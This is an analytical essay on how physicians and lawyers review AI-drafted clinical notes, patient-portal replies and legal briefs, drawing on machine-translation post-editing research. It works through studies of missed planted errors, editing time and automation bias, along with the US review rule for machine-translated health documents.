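A supervising physician or law partner who starts from an edited text should miss errors they would have found by starting from the source material. This prediction has the weakest support of the six. In Google's comparison of workflows, a second round of human revision did not improve the German translation. When Google's researchers gave raters false error marks, the raters left some of them in place. But raters who started from a colleague's marks also found many errors the colleague had missed, so a second reading has some value.

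A fair test would give half the supervisors the signed note first and the other half the recording of the visit first. If both groups find the same errors, the prediction fails.

### One fall in three documents

An invented example shows how well the comparison with translators holds up. A warehouse worker becomes dizzy at the top of a staircase and falls. She sees a physician and later sues her employer over a loose handrail. The order of events matters to both the physician and the lawyers. Dizziness before a fall leads a physician to consider the heart, blood pressure and medicines, while dizziness after it suggests a head injury. In court, dizziness before the fall gives the employer another explanation for the accident.

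Suppose a translator, a physician and a lawyer each receive a draft about the fall, and each draft has the same three kinds of error.

| | Translator | Physician | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | English version of a Spanish clinic's letter | Note of the visit | Brief against the employer |
| Wrong meaning | "She became dizzy after she fell." | "She became dizzy after she fell." | "The fall left her dizzy." |
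| Omission | The sentence about her new blood pressure tablets | Her new blood pressure tablets | A similar case that the worker lost |
| Invention | A sentence with no Spanish original | A normal neurological examination that nobody did | A court decision that does not exist |
| Available for checking | The Spanish letter, beside the draft | Memory, the chart and perhaps a recording | The case file and all published law |

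### What the reviewer can check against

The translator can correct the order of events in seconds because the Spanish sentence is in the next column. The physician has to remember what the patient told him, perhaps several patients ago, or search the recording if the software kept one, which takes longer. The lawyer can look up the fall in the medical record, but if the physician signed the wrong version, the record will contain the same error as the brief.

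Errors of meaning in fluent text are therefore more likely to go uncorrected in medicine and law than in translation. The Greek professionals had the source text on the same screen, yet they looked at it for less than half as long when they post-edited as when they translated from scratch. Reviewers who have to open another file or listen to a recording will presumably check the source less often than translators do.

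Physicians have an advantage over most translators, who know about the events only from the source text. Physicians were present at the visit, so a sentence that contradicts their memory may strike them as wrong before they check anything. This weakens the prediction that reviewers catch a small share of errors, at least for notes that physicians sign straight after the visit. The advantage should shrink as the hours pass, which researchers could test by comparing notes signed promptly with notes signed late.

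The distance from the source also makes the prediction about time less certain. Reviewers' time could fall almost as much as their typing if they stop consulting the source, but the draft may save no time if a lawyer reads every decision that the brief cites.

A bilingual reader can compare a signed translation with its source text years later, but nobody can check a clinician's note against the visit in the same way unless the visit was recorded.

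### What the draft leaves out

Translation software shows each Spanish sentence beside its English version, so a missing sentence leaves an obvious gap. Smaller omissions are harder to see. In QE4PE, only 10 of 24 professionals restored a "no" that the researchers had removed. But the translator can still find an omission by checking the source text line by line.

A physician who reviews a note has no such procedure. A good note leaves out small talk and most of what else people said during the visit, so a missing mention of the blood pressure tablets doesn't stand out. To notice it, the physician has to ask himself what the note should contain. The lawyer's position is harder still, because he can check every decision that the brief cites and not learn about the case that the worker lost.

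These omissions strengthen the prediction that reviewers miss errors of meaning, but they also make it harder to test. In translation, raters can mark the errors in a draft before anyone edits it, although they often disagree. Before raters can mark the omissions in a clinical note, they have to agree on which facts it should include. Most physicians would record a new medicine when a patient has fallen, but they might differ over whether to record her difficult week at work. The measured share of omissions that physicians catch will therefore depend on how complete a note the researchers expected.

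Selection also weakens the prediction that edits are a poor guide to how carefully a draft was reviewed. If the physician adds "started new blood pressure tablets on Monday", that fact must have come from his memory, the chart or the patient, so it's good evidence that he consulted something other than the draft. Replacing "became dizzy" with "felt dizzy" is not. A plain edit rate would score the addition higher, but only because it has more words. Someone who has both the draft and the signed note could count the added facts instead, though a note without additions might have started from a complete draft.

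### Inventions, unasked questions and wrong judgments

Machine translation sometimes invents content, but this is a small part of the problem in the studies so far. In the French abstracts, Minder and colleagues found invented content only in eTranslation's drafts. A translator can recognise an invented sentence because nothing in the source text corresponds to it.

The normal neurological examination in the physician's draft is more dangerous because readers expect one in a note about a fall. But the physician can catch the error without research, since he knows whether he did the examination. The lawyer can search for a court decision to find out whether it exists. The prediction that reviewers catch a small share of errors is therefore weaker for inventions than for subtle distortions, provided the reviewer makes the simple check.

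Inventions also give an outside reader better evidence than other errors do of whether a professional checked the draft. A careful physician could misremember the order of a patient's symptoms, but a careful lawyer is much less likely to sign a brief that cites a decision he never looked up. One invented decision in a signed brief is strong evidence that nobody checked that citation, but a brief with only real citations is weak evidence of care, since the draft may have been right from the start.

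Other failures have no counterpart in translation. Suppose nobody asked the worker whether she had ever fainted before. The note can be a perfect record of the visit and still lack the most useful fact. Comparing the draft with a recording would not reveal this, and the physician would have to contact her again. The translation studies don't predict how often reviewers notice that a question was never asked.

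The translation studies are not much more help with wrong judgments. If the Spanish clinic diagnosed concussion when the cause was the tablets, a translator who writes "concussion" has done the job correctly, but a physician who signs a drafted diagnosis of concussion has made a medical error.

The prediction about wording may not extend to a draft's diagnosis. Translators often keep a phrase because it is one of several good ones, while a diagnosis is usually either right or wrong, and physicians have trained to reach their own. If physicians do keep wrong diagnoses, a likelier cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The translation studies have some evidence of this bias, such as the planted errors that professionals left in, but not in decisions like diagnosis.

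### Writing as a way of reaching a conclusion

The Spanish letter already contains the clinic's reasoning, and the translator has to convey it. A physician who writes a note from scratch may still be working out what happened, and may see the connection between the tablets, the dizziness and the fall only when he puts them in order. A lawyer who tries to write out how the loose handrail led to the fall may discover that the evidence does not support it. Someone who edits a finished draft can skip that work, and the document will not show it.

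This makes the prediction that signed texts stay close to their drafts more important. A draft translation mainly influences the wording, but a draft clinical note could influence the diagnosis, and a draft brief could influence the legal argument. It also changes how to interpret saved time, because clinicians and lawyers may otherwise have spent some of that time thinking.

How much this matters probably depends on the document. Much of a clinical note records routine facts, and a physician who does not have to type them may have more attention for the patient. A poor draft may even make a physician think harder, because a physician who disagrees with it has to work out why. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give physicians the same cases with and without a drafted assessment and compare their diagnoses rather than their wording.

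### Reviewers who know the subject

Translators are experts in language who may know less about the subject than the person who wrote the source text. Physicians and lawyers know the subject, and the draft is usually in a language they work in every day. The translation study closest to their situation is the 2026 comparison by Minder and colleagues, in which many of the specialists were language-technology researchers editing French versions of their own abstracts. They already knew what the text should mean, as a physician who was present at the visit would.

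Both groups had instructions to make the text clear and acceptable for a French-language journal without using machine translation tools. The specialists corrected 72 percent of the errors in the drafts and the translators 54 percent. The specialists left an average of 1.6 terminology errors per text and the translators 2.6, while the raw drafts had between 4.5 and 8.1, depending on the system. Starting from eTranslation's poor drafts lowered the quality of the translators' finished texts but hardly affected the specialists' texts.

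If physicians and lawyers behave like these specialists, they will catch more errors than translators do and move further from the draft. This weakens the predictions that signed texts stay close to the draft and that reviewers catch only a small share of its errors, but it supports the prediction about needless changes. Of the specialists' 417 changes, 132 (32 percent) were to wording that was already correct, compared with 75 of the translators' 302 (25 percent). In both groups, some of these changes introduced errors.

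The specialists' finished abstracts averaged 196 words, 12 percent more than the drafts, while the translators' versions were only 1 percent longer. Yet details were often missing from the specialists' abstracts despite their subject knowledge, perhaps because authors fill them in from memory, and the translators' texts were more faithful to the content of the originals. A physician who remembers the blood pressure tablets could likewise fail to notice that they are missing from the note, but the next physician to read it would not have that memory.

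Subject experts would probably do worse in a busy clinic than they did in the study. The specialists in the study had the whole English text to compare with the French, had no patients waiting, and presumably knew a good deal about how language software fails.

Physicians and lawyers also sign as authors. Clients often tell translators to keep as much of the draft as possible, but a physician can rewrite a note completely, which is another reason to expect more preferential changes. Responsibility for the result might make signers more careful, though it is hard to know by how much. The people who edited drafts of their own wedding vows judged the results to be in their own style, although measurements suggested otherwise, so signers may also stop noticing which words came from the machine.

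A translation agency can have a reviser compare the edited text with its source. A physician signs a note as its author, and the note usually goes straight into the record, where the next reader is a colleague who relies on it instead of checking it. Errors should therefore pass from reader to reader more easily in medicine than in translation.

### The US rule on translated health texts

For translated documents in health care, US law requires the reviewer to be a language expert. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. One regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.201, covers machine translation. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online text of the regulation, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation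 in any of these cases:

- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source document contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Instructions for a patient leaving hospital would normally meet at least one of these conditions. The translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both written languages and be able to translate "without changes, omissions, or additions", as eCFR's *Definitions* puts it. A physician who knows the medicine but speaks only some Spanish would not qualify. The US Department of Health and Human Services warned hospitals in a 2024 letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, that an employee's own claim of proficiency is not enough.

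The letter, which explains the department's view but does not bind the public, also covers emergencies. An ambulance crew with no other language help may use machine translation, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. Where the rule requires no review, the department advises warning patients that the translation may contain errors.

In an earlier explanation reported by Slator, the department accepted automated translation only if a qualified translator had checked its accuracy and made any necessary corrections. The current regulation requires review without describing it, and sets no minimum time and requires neither a line-by-line comparison nor a record of what the translator changed. Its definition of machine translation also excludes any text that a qualified translator has reviewed, so a quick look and a thorough check give the document the same legal status.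 Hospitals still have a separate duty to provide accurate language services, but a patient cannot tell from the finished sheet how it was reviewed.

The review requirement remains in force, although in October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the rule that extended protection against sex discrimination to gender identity. The department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the voided provisions, and 92.201 is not among them. In June 2026 HHS announced that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against discrimination by national origin, which includes a person's language.

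In July 2026 the department also ended liability for unintentional discriminatory effects under a separate law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (HHS, 2026). LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that this change applies only to Title VI.

The rule does not apply to an English note that a language model drafts and a physician signs, since nobody has translated anything. It is less clear how the rule would apply if a model wrote a reply to a patient directly in Spanish, with no English original for a translator to compare it with.

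Even where the rule clearly applies, it cannot correct an error the physician missed. Suppose the physician signs the note with the dizziness wrongly placed after the fall. The hospital copies that sentence into the worker's discharge sheet and has software translate it into Spanish. A qualified translator compares the two versions and finds that they match. Her job is to translate without changes, so she leaves the sentence as it is.

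## Physicians editing drafted replies to patients

Patients can write to their physicians through a patient portal, a secure website linked to their medical record. More than 100 health systems use a language model to draft replies to these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The physician sees the message and the draft, and either edits the draft or starts a blank reply.

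A drafted reply is easier to check in one respect than a drafted visit note, because the patient's message stays on the screen, as the source text does for a translator. But the message contains only the question, so the physician has to judge the draft from medical knowledge and the patient's chart.

### Four planted errors

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch errors in these drafts. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 invented patient messages with drafted replies. The physicians edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained an error.

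| Error in the draft | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|
| A misspelled medicine name | The spelling itself, or a list of the patient's medicines |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Current vaccination guidance |
| No recognition that the symptoms could mean a blood clot and were urgent | The patient's message |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | The message about the child |

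Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so a reply about stomach viruses sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't think of diabetes.

In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, only one of 20 physicians corrected all four faulty drafts, and on average they missed two thirds of them. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Yet 15 of the 20 agreed afterwards that the drafts were safe to use, and 18 agreed that they were trustworthy.

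These figures support the prediction that edits are a poor guide to how carefully a draft was checked. If at least 13 physicians missed an error and at most nine of them sent the draft unchanged, then at least four edited the reply and still left the error in it. Someone who saw a physician's edits to the reply about the child would have been wrong to conclude that it was safe. The parent would have found it even harder to judge the reply's safety, since it was fluent and came from the family's own physician.

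The results fit less well with the prediction that most errors left in a signed text will be fluent ones. Three of the four errors were fluent, but the fourth was a misspelled medicine name that a careful reader could have spotted without checking another source, and at least 13 physicians left it in. One misspelling is too little evidence to reject the prediction, but it suggests that some physicians were skimming the drafts.

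Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts made physicians less alert to the bad ones. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were sound, and people tend to monitor a machine less closely the more reliable it seems. They also mention automation bias, fatigue, and a tendency to stop looking for other diagnoses once one seems plausible as possible causes. These are reasonable guesses, but every participant saw the same mixture of drafts, so the results don't show which of them explain the missed errors. To find out whether better drafts lower the share of errors that physicians catch, researchers would have to give some physicians many faulty drafts and others few.

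The study also had no group that wrote replies without drafts. Physicians writing without a draft wouldn't inherit a machine's misspelling, but they could well give outdated vaccination advice or mistake ketoacidosis for a virus. So the study shows how often physicians leave errors in a draft, but not whether patients would have received better replies without one. The professional translators in the QE4PE experiment, who also had no marks to help them, corrected 44 percent of the planted errors, compared with about a third for the physicians. The errors were too different to rank the two groups, but both left more than half uncorrected.

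### Cataract questions answered in three ways

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, did include answers written from scratch, although they planted no errors. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery that patients had asked a chatbot. Three different doctors answered each question. One wrote from scratch, one edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and one could change the draft only by typing instructions to the model, such as "remove the first sentence". A separate group of doctors then rated the answers without being told how each had been produced.

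| | From scratch | Editing | Instructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 s | 28 s | 46 s |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 s | 85 s |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Answers that raters called harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Answers that started from a draft scored significantly higher for accuracy, completeness and safety. A typical from-scratch answer was one short sentence, so the raters could probably guess from length which answers came from a model, and the test was only nominally blind. Still, this result usefully balances the simulation by Biro and colleagues, because hurried physicians make their own errors and omissions, and a decent draft can prevent some of them.

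The times partly support the prediction that typing will fall more than total time. Doctors who edited directly typed nothing for 110 of the 144 answers, while their average time fell by 46 percent. But all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged. When they changed a draft, they took about as long as doctors who wrote an answer from scratch, perhaps because they edited most on the harder questions.

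Based on the averages, doctors spent about 21 seconds on each draft they approved unchanged. Those drafts were roughly 357 characters (about 60 words) long, so 21 seconds is enough to read the question and the draft once, but little more. An experienced surgeon may not need more time for a routine question. These questions were general and didn't require opening a chart, as a physician answering a particular patient would have to do.

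Some doctors told Sharma and colleagues that they had knowingly left advice they disagreed with in the drafted replies. One surgeon tells his own patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, but he kept a draft that allowed it after one week because it was "not completely wrong". This goes beyond the priming seen in translation, because the draft changed the medical advice and the patient would have taken it as the surgeon's own recommendation. The example is one doctor's recollection, but another participant said that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

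The evidence supports the prediction about needless changes less well. Across both ways of working with a draft, Sharma and colleagues counted 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content, 63 deletions, 43 additions and only 9 rewordings. Most of the edits did not correct errors, but few look like matters of taste. Doctors cut text because they thought long answers would confuse patients, and they added local details, such as prices in rupees and advice to avoid dust. They also corrected some real mistakes, including a false statement in one draft that surgeons do not put a needle into the eye during the operation. Additions like the advice on dust are better evidence of attention than deletions are.

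When doctors changed the text by instructing the model, it did something other than what they had asked in five cases, such as deleting the second sentence instead of the third. The doctors caught these errors because the software highlighted every change. Nine of the answers they edited directly contained grammatical mistakes, punctuation errors or informal phrasing. A patient who noticed a clumsy sentence might reasonably take it as a sign that a person had worked on the reply.

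### Replies to cancer patients

The best evidence that edited replies stay close to their drafts comes from a 2024 study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The researchers used GPT-4 to create 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question for the clinic. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions themselves. They later edited GPT-4's answers without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them, and thought a person had written 31 percent of them.

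The edited replies were closer in length and content to the drafts than to the replies physicians had written unaided. The drafts gave more background information and fewer direct instructions than the unaided replies, and the physicians often kept the background. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also reports that physicians became more consistent with one another when they worked from drafts. Compared with the unaided replies, the edited replies fit the prediction that signed texts will stay close to the draft and become more alike.

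Keeping the extra background may have been a good decision, and the physicians apparently thought it useful to patients, but the change in instructions matters more. The physicians judged that 7.1 percent of the drafts could put a patient at risk if nobody edited them, and 0.6 percent could lead to a death, most often because the draft's advice to get medical care was not urgent enough. A reply that keeps the draft's balance of more explanation and less direction is more likely to have this weakness. Mass General Brigham's account does not include the number of risky drafts that the physicians made safe.

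### Drafts that clinicians used and discarded at Stanford

In daily work, unlike in simulations, clinicians can ignore the draft. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, collected 146,681 sets of patient message, machine draft and clinician's reply from Stanford Health Care, covering three months from October 2024. These data could show how much clinicians changed, but Chen and colleagues instead built software to find errors in the drafts, because they consider edit distance, a count of the changes between two texts, a superficial measure of quality.

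Their software uses a language model to check each draft against a list of 59 types of error. The model also receives up to five similar messages from the archive, with the replies clinicians sent. The researchers ran the software on 1,570 messages and compared the drafts clinicians had used with those they had discarded.

| | Drafts | Errors found | Errors per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians used the draft | 132 | 36 | 0.27 |
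| Clinicians discarded the draft | 1,438 | 989 | 0.69 |

Clinicians evidently rejected many of the worst drafts. Errors such as unanswered questions, a wrong name in the greeting, and information from another patient's record were rarer in the drafts they used. Physicians in the simulation could also have rewritten a bad draft, but they had no stream of other drafts from which to pick the good ones. An edit rate is calculated only on the drafts clinicians kept, so it does not measure the checking they do when they choose which drafts to use.

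A few subtle errors, including failing to refer an urgent problem onwards and leaving out advice on when to seek help, were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. This fits the prediction about fluent errors, but the evidence is weak. The largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two cases in 132 drafts.

The error counts are also uncertain. When a physician reviewed 100 of the drafts, the software and the physician assigned exactly the same error types to only half. The software found clinical reasoning problems in 36 drafts and the physician found them in 54, while the software flagged communication problems twice as often as the physician did. The software therefore probably undercounts the errors that matter most to patients. The counts also cover the drafts, not the replies clinicians sent, so editing may have removed some of the problems in the 36 drafts.

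### Estimating edits at Dartmouth

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much clinicians would edit drafted replies without having anyone edit them. Their hospital system, Dartmouth Health, did not allow the drafting models to be used on live patient messages. The researchers gave the models messages that clinicians had already answered, or that they had paid clinicians to write ideal answers to, and compared the drafts with the clinicians' replies.

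The comparison works sentence by sentence. A language model looks in the draft for content that matches each sentence of the clinician's reply. Whatever it finds is a match, whatever is missing from the draft is an expected addition, and whatever remains unmatched in the draft is an expected deletion. Two ratios follow from these counts, and the edit-F1 score combines them:

precision = matches ÷ (matches + deletions)

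recall = matches ÷ (matches + additions)

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft has six sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and two sentences match. The clinician would have to delete four sentences from the draft and add two. Precision is 2/6, recall is 2/4, and the edit-F1 score is 0.40.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a prompt that described the themes clinicians usually cover, had the best result (0.26) on the test that included commercial models. Its drafts contained about 43 percent of the content in the clinicians' replies, but clinicians would have had to delete about 80 percent of what was in the drafts. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that the best models would cut clinicians' edits by 25 to 26 percent.

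The score is hard to defend as a measure of saved work and is better understood as a measure of overlap between two replies. In the example, the score of 0.40 would mean 40 percent fewer edits, yet the clinician makes six changes to the draft and would have written only four sentences from scratch. The formula also treats deleting a sentence the same as writing one, although deleting is quicker.

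The measure also assumes that clinicians would turn every draft into exactly the reply they would have written alone. This is very unlikely, since translators, oncologists and ophthalmologists in the priming studies all kept wording or content that they would not have produced themselves. The measure is therefore closer to TER, which compares machine output with an independent translation, than to HTER, which counts what an editor changed. Clinicians would probably edit much less than the measure implies, because many of the differences are harmless and because they would miss some of the harmful ones.

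Clinicians answer the same message differently, and the score counts those differences as edits. The best evidence is a comparison in which Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. The average score was 0.24, about the same as for the best models, but few physicians would rewrite three quarters of a competent colleague's reply.

The study is more informative about what drafts leave out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, but three small models with no special prompt or training did so in only 2 percent of their drafts. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89 percent of their drafts, compared with 34 percent of the clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and worried about constant nausea. The draft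 suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. Her physician's reply asked whether she could be pregnant. An editor who began with the draft could have improved the dietary advice without thinking of that question, and comparing the draft with the final reply would not show that it was missing.

Timothy Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians have to change less than 30 percent of the content. He thinks that changing 75 percent may take longer than writing from scratch. The team has not yet measured editing time.

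### Adoption and time in Groningen

In a live trial at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, 100 clinicians from 14 specialties answered 919 patient messages between March and June 2024. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* that the clinicians started from GPT-4's draft in 58 percent of cases. This figure overstates how much they relied on the drafts, because in 302 of those 529 replies, less than a tenth of the text matched the draft by the researchers' main measure. Clinicians kept a meaningful part of the draft in only 227 replies, about a quarter of all the messages.

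The trial used three measures of editing:

- ROUGE-1, which the researchers interpret as the share of the draft's words that appear in the sent reply.
- BLEU-1, which divides the number of matching words by the total number of words and supplies the 10 percent threshold.
- "Words adjusted", which is the difference in length between the draft and the sent reply, divided by the length of the draft.

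The table gives the median scores.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-1 | Words adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 46% |
| From the draft, under 10% match | 302 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 51% |
| From the draft, 10% match or more | 227 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 18% |

"Words adjusted" is the weakest of the three measures. A clinician who replaced every word of a 50-word draft with 50 others would score zero. The score is also 46 percent for replies that did not start from the draft, slightly lower than for replies in which the clinician opened the draft and discarded most of it.

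ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 do compare the words themselves, but they give very different results for the middle group. The typical reply there shared 58 percent of its draft's words by one score and almost none by the other. How often clinicians "used" the drafts therefore depends heavily on the choice of score. Both scores ignore word order, which HTER takes into account. Like HTER, they also don't account for meaning, and Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues acknowledge that they miss synonyms and nuance.

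One exchange from the trial shows how poorly such a score measures changes in substance. A patient had asked about sending in a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft recommended waiting until three weeks had passed, because the virus can remain in the stool that long. The clinician wrote a longer, warmer reply that advised waiting four weeks and said what the clinic would do if the result was high. The new interval and the plan for a high result are medical decisions, but the change from three weeks to four involves fewer words than the courtesy of wishing the patient a quick recovery.

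The high scores in the last row fit the prediction that signed replies stay close to the draft. They are weaker evidence than the Boston study, because clinicians presumably started from the draft when they already agreed with it, and because the threshold guaranteed that the replies in that row would resemble their drafts.

The time measurements more clearly support the prediction about typing and time. They are medians from the hospital's computer logs, so the first two columns do not add up to the third.

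| How the clinician replied | Reading before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, under 10% match | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| From the draft, 10% match or more | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Clinicians who kept part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started from a blank page, but 19 seconds more reading. The total times did not differ significantly. Replies that kept part of the draft were longer, at 54 words compared with 34.

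In the extra 19 seconds, clinicians had to read a draft of about 53 words and do any check against the patient's chart. That is enough time to read the draft but little else, although they could also have checked facts while writing. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues infer from the editing and the moderate use of the drafts that clinicians used them safely. Their data can't establish this because nobody counted errors in the drafts or the replies.

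Clinicians started from the draft in 30 percent of gastroenterology replies but 95 percent of neurology replies. To comply with European rules on medical devices, the hospital had instructed the model not to give medical advice, which made the drafts less useful.

### Adoption and time in New York

NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a much larger study in New York, where 75 health professionals could use drafts for more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024. They started from the draft in 19.4 percent of the cases in which they saw one. Use rose from 12 to 20 percent as the hospital improved its prompts. The median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without, a saving of 7 percent.

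Even that small saving may not have reduced the total workload. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that received no reply. Those drafts gave clinicians more to read or skip. The comparison was also not random, because clinicians chose when to use a draft. They may have used drafts more often for simple messages, which take less time anyway.

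The New York measure records which button the clinician pressed and how long the reply took, but not how much of the draft remained in the final reply. It would therefore count a reply that kept the whole draft and one that kept none of it in the same way. In Groningen, more than half of the replies that started from a draft kept less than a tenth of it.

Studies at other American hospitals found similarly modest use of drafts and little time saved. In a trial that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians with access to drafts spent significantly longer reading and sent longer replies, but the time they took to reply did not change. In a Stanford pilot, clinicians used a fifth of the drafts and saved no time, but reported less workload and exhaustion. A 2026 review, *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, cites a pilot in which support staff saved 23 seconds per message and clinicians only 3. This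 may be because support staff deal with more routine questions, which need less checking, though the figures alone do not show this.

In one hospital's pilot, clinicians used 17.5 percent of the drafts, but only 2.6 percent with minimal edits or none, according to Hu and colleagues. If both figures are shares of all the drafts, clinicians left about one in seven of the drafts they used nearly untouched. The ophthalmologists left three quarters untouched, but they were answering general questions in an experiment with a newer model. Edits made in live use show little about how well clinicians checked the replies, because clinicians often changed drafts for tone or length, and a physician who has shortened a reply may not have questioned its advice.

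### Newer models and fewer edits

Most of these live measurements come from GPT-4 drafts of 2023 and 2024. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, tested how editing changes when the drafts improve. At the Mayo Clinic, six clinicians compared three drafted replies to each of 51 messages from cancer patients. One draft came from Epic's tool. The others came from systems the hospital had built with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the patient's records more widely. The clinicians did not know which system wrote which draft, and they could consult the records.

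| Drafting system | Overall quality, 1 to 5 | Editing needed, 1 (none) to 4 (major) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4.1 system | 4.27 | 1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro system | 4.39 | 1.41 |

The clinicians thought that about 70 percent of the drafts from the hospital's own systems needed no editing, compared with about 28 percent of Epic's. This supports the prediction that edit rates fall as drafts improve, but the clinicians only estimated the editing effort and did not edit any drafts. The researchers also left out messages that depended on earlier correspondence or attached images, so drafts would probably need more work in an ordinary inbox.

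Cao and colleagues warn that less editing does not necessarily mean less work, because someone still has to verify the facts about the patient and the medical recommendations. If 70 percent of drafts need no changes, a careful physician and a careless one will usually send the same reply.

The ratings also suggest that checking drafts is difficult. The six clinicians agreed fairly well on how empathetic and complete a reply was, with agreement scores of 0.61 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on correctness was only 0.25. So when one clinician judges a draft correct and ready to send, that is weak evidence that a colleague with the same chart would agree.

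## Physicians editing drafted clinical notes

Language models draft clinical notes from two kinds of source. Some systems summarise what staff have entered in the patient's medical record. Others, usually called ambient AI scribes, record the conversation during a visit and write a note from the transcript. In both cases the physician edits the draft and signs it as the author. A draft based on the record is easier to check, because the physician can read the source on the same computer, as a translator can.

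### Discharge notes at a hospital in Seoul

The most informative experiment used drafts based on the patient's record. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a system that drafts the note a patient takes away from the emergency department, which covers the reason for the visit, the tests and the plan. To build it, they trained Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, on medical text and then on 592 real discharge cases.

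Six emergency physicians each wrote notes for the same 50 past cases, first from scratch and then, after an hour's break, by editing the model's drafts in the note field. The cases came in a different order the second time. Three other emergency physicians then rated the from-scratch notes, the raw drafts and the edited drafts from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds, a saving of 54 percent. The design probably exaggerates this, because the draft always came second, when the physicians had already read the case and written a note about it. These are the average ratings:

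| | From scratch | Raw draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes scored higher than the from-scratch notes on all four measures. Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. The physicians may have cut useful details along with the padding.

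But the evidence that editing did harm is weak. The raters agreed least about correctness, with a score of 0.39 where 1 is perfect agreement. They also saw each draft six times, once for each physician. When Song and colleagues counted only the first time a rater saw each case, the edited notes were still more concise than the drafts, but the other differences were no longer significant. The edited notes' advantage over notes written from scratch also shrank, and only the difference in usefulness remained significant.

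### Six omissions and one invention

Song and colleagues also audited the 50 drafts for missing and invented content. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the error, and the least experienced one left it in.

That is a much better result than in the simulated patient replies, where physicians missed two thirds of the planted errors, but it is based on a single error. The physicians had also worked on the same case earlier that day and could check the record to resolve the question.

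Six other drafts omitted something. For each omission, the researchers checked the six notes that the physicians had written from scratch about the same patient. The same item was missing from 21 of these 36 notes, or 58 percent.

This comparison matters because an omission that remains after editing may not be an error. Recording a splint that nobody applied is wrong in any note, but leaving out a detail is an error only if the note should have included it, and physicians disagree about that. If most physicians who have not seen the draft also leave the detail out, its absence from an edited note may reflect what physicians think a discharge note needs.

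The from-scratch notes also help show how many omissions the draft caused. Suppose the items had been missing from 30 of the 36 edited notes. Without the comparison, the draft would seem responsible for all 30. But physicians omitted the items from 21 of the notes they wrote from scratch, so the draft would account for only about nine.

Song and colleagues looked for the invented splint in the edited notes but looked for the omitted items only in the from-scratch notes, so their study does not show how often physicians restored something the draft had left out.

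They conclude that the missing items were probably unimportant. That is plausible, but physicians who spend little more than a minute on a note may also forget things that matter. The 58 percent is also an average over six items, so it may combine items that all six physicians leave out, which are probably optional, with items that five of them record, which probably are not.

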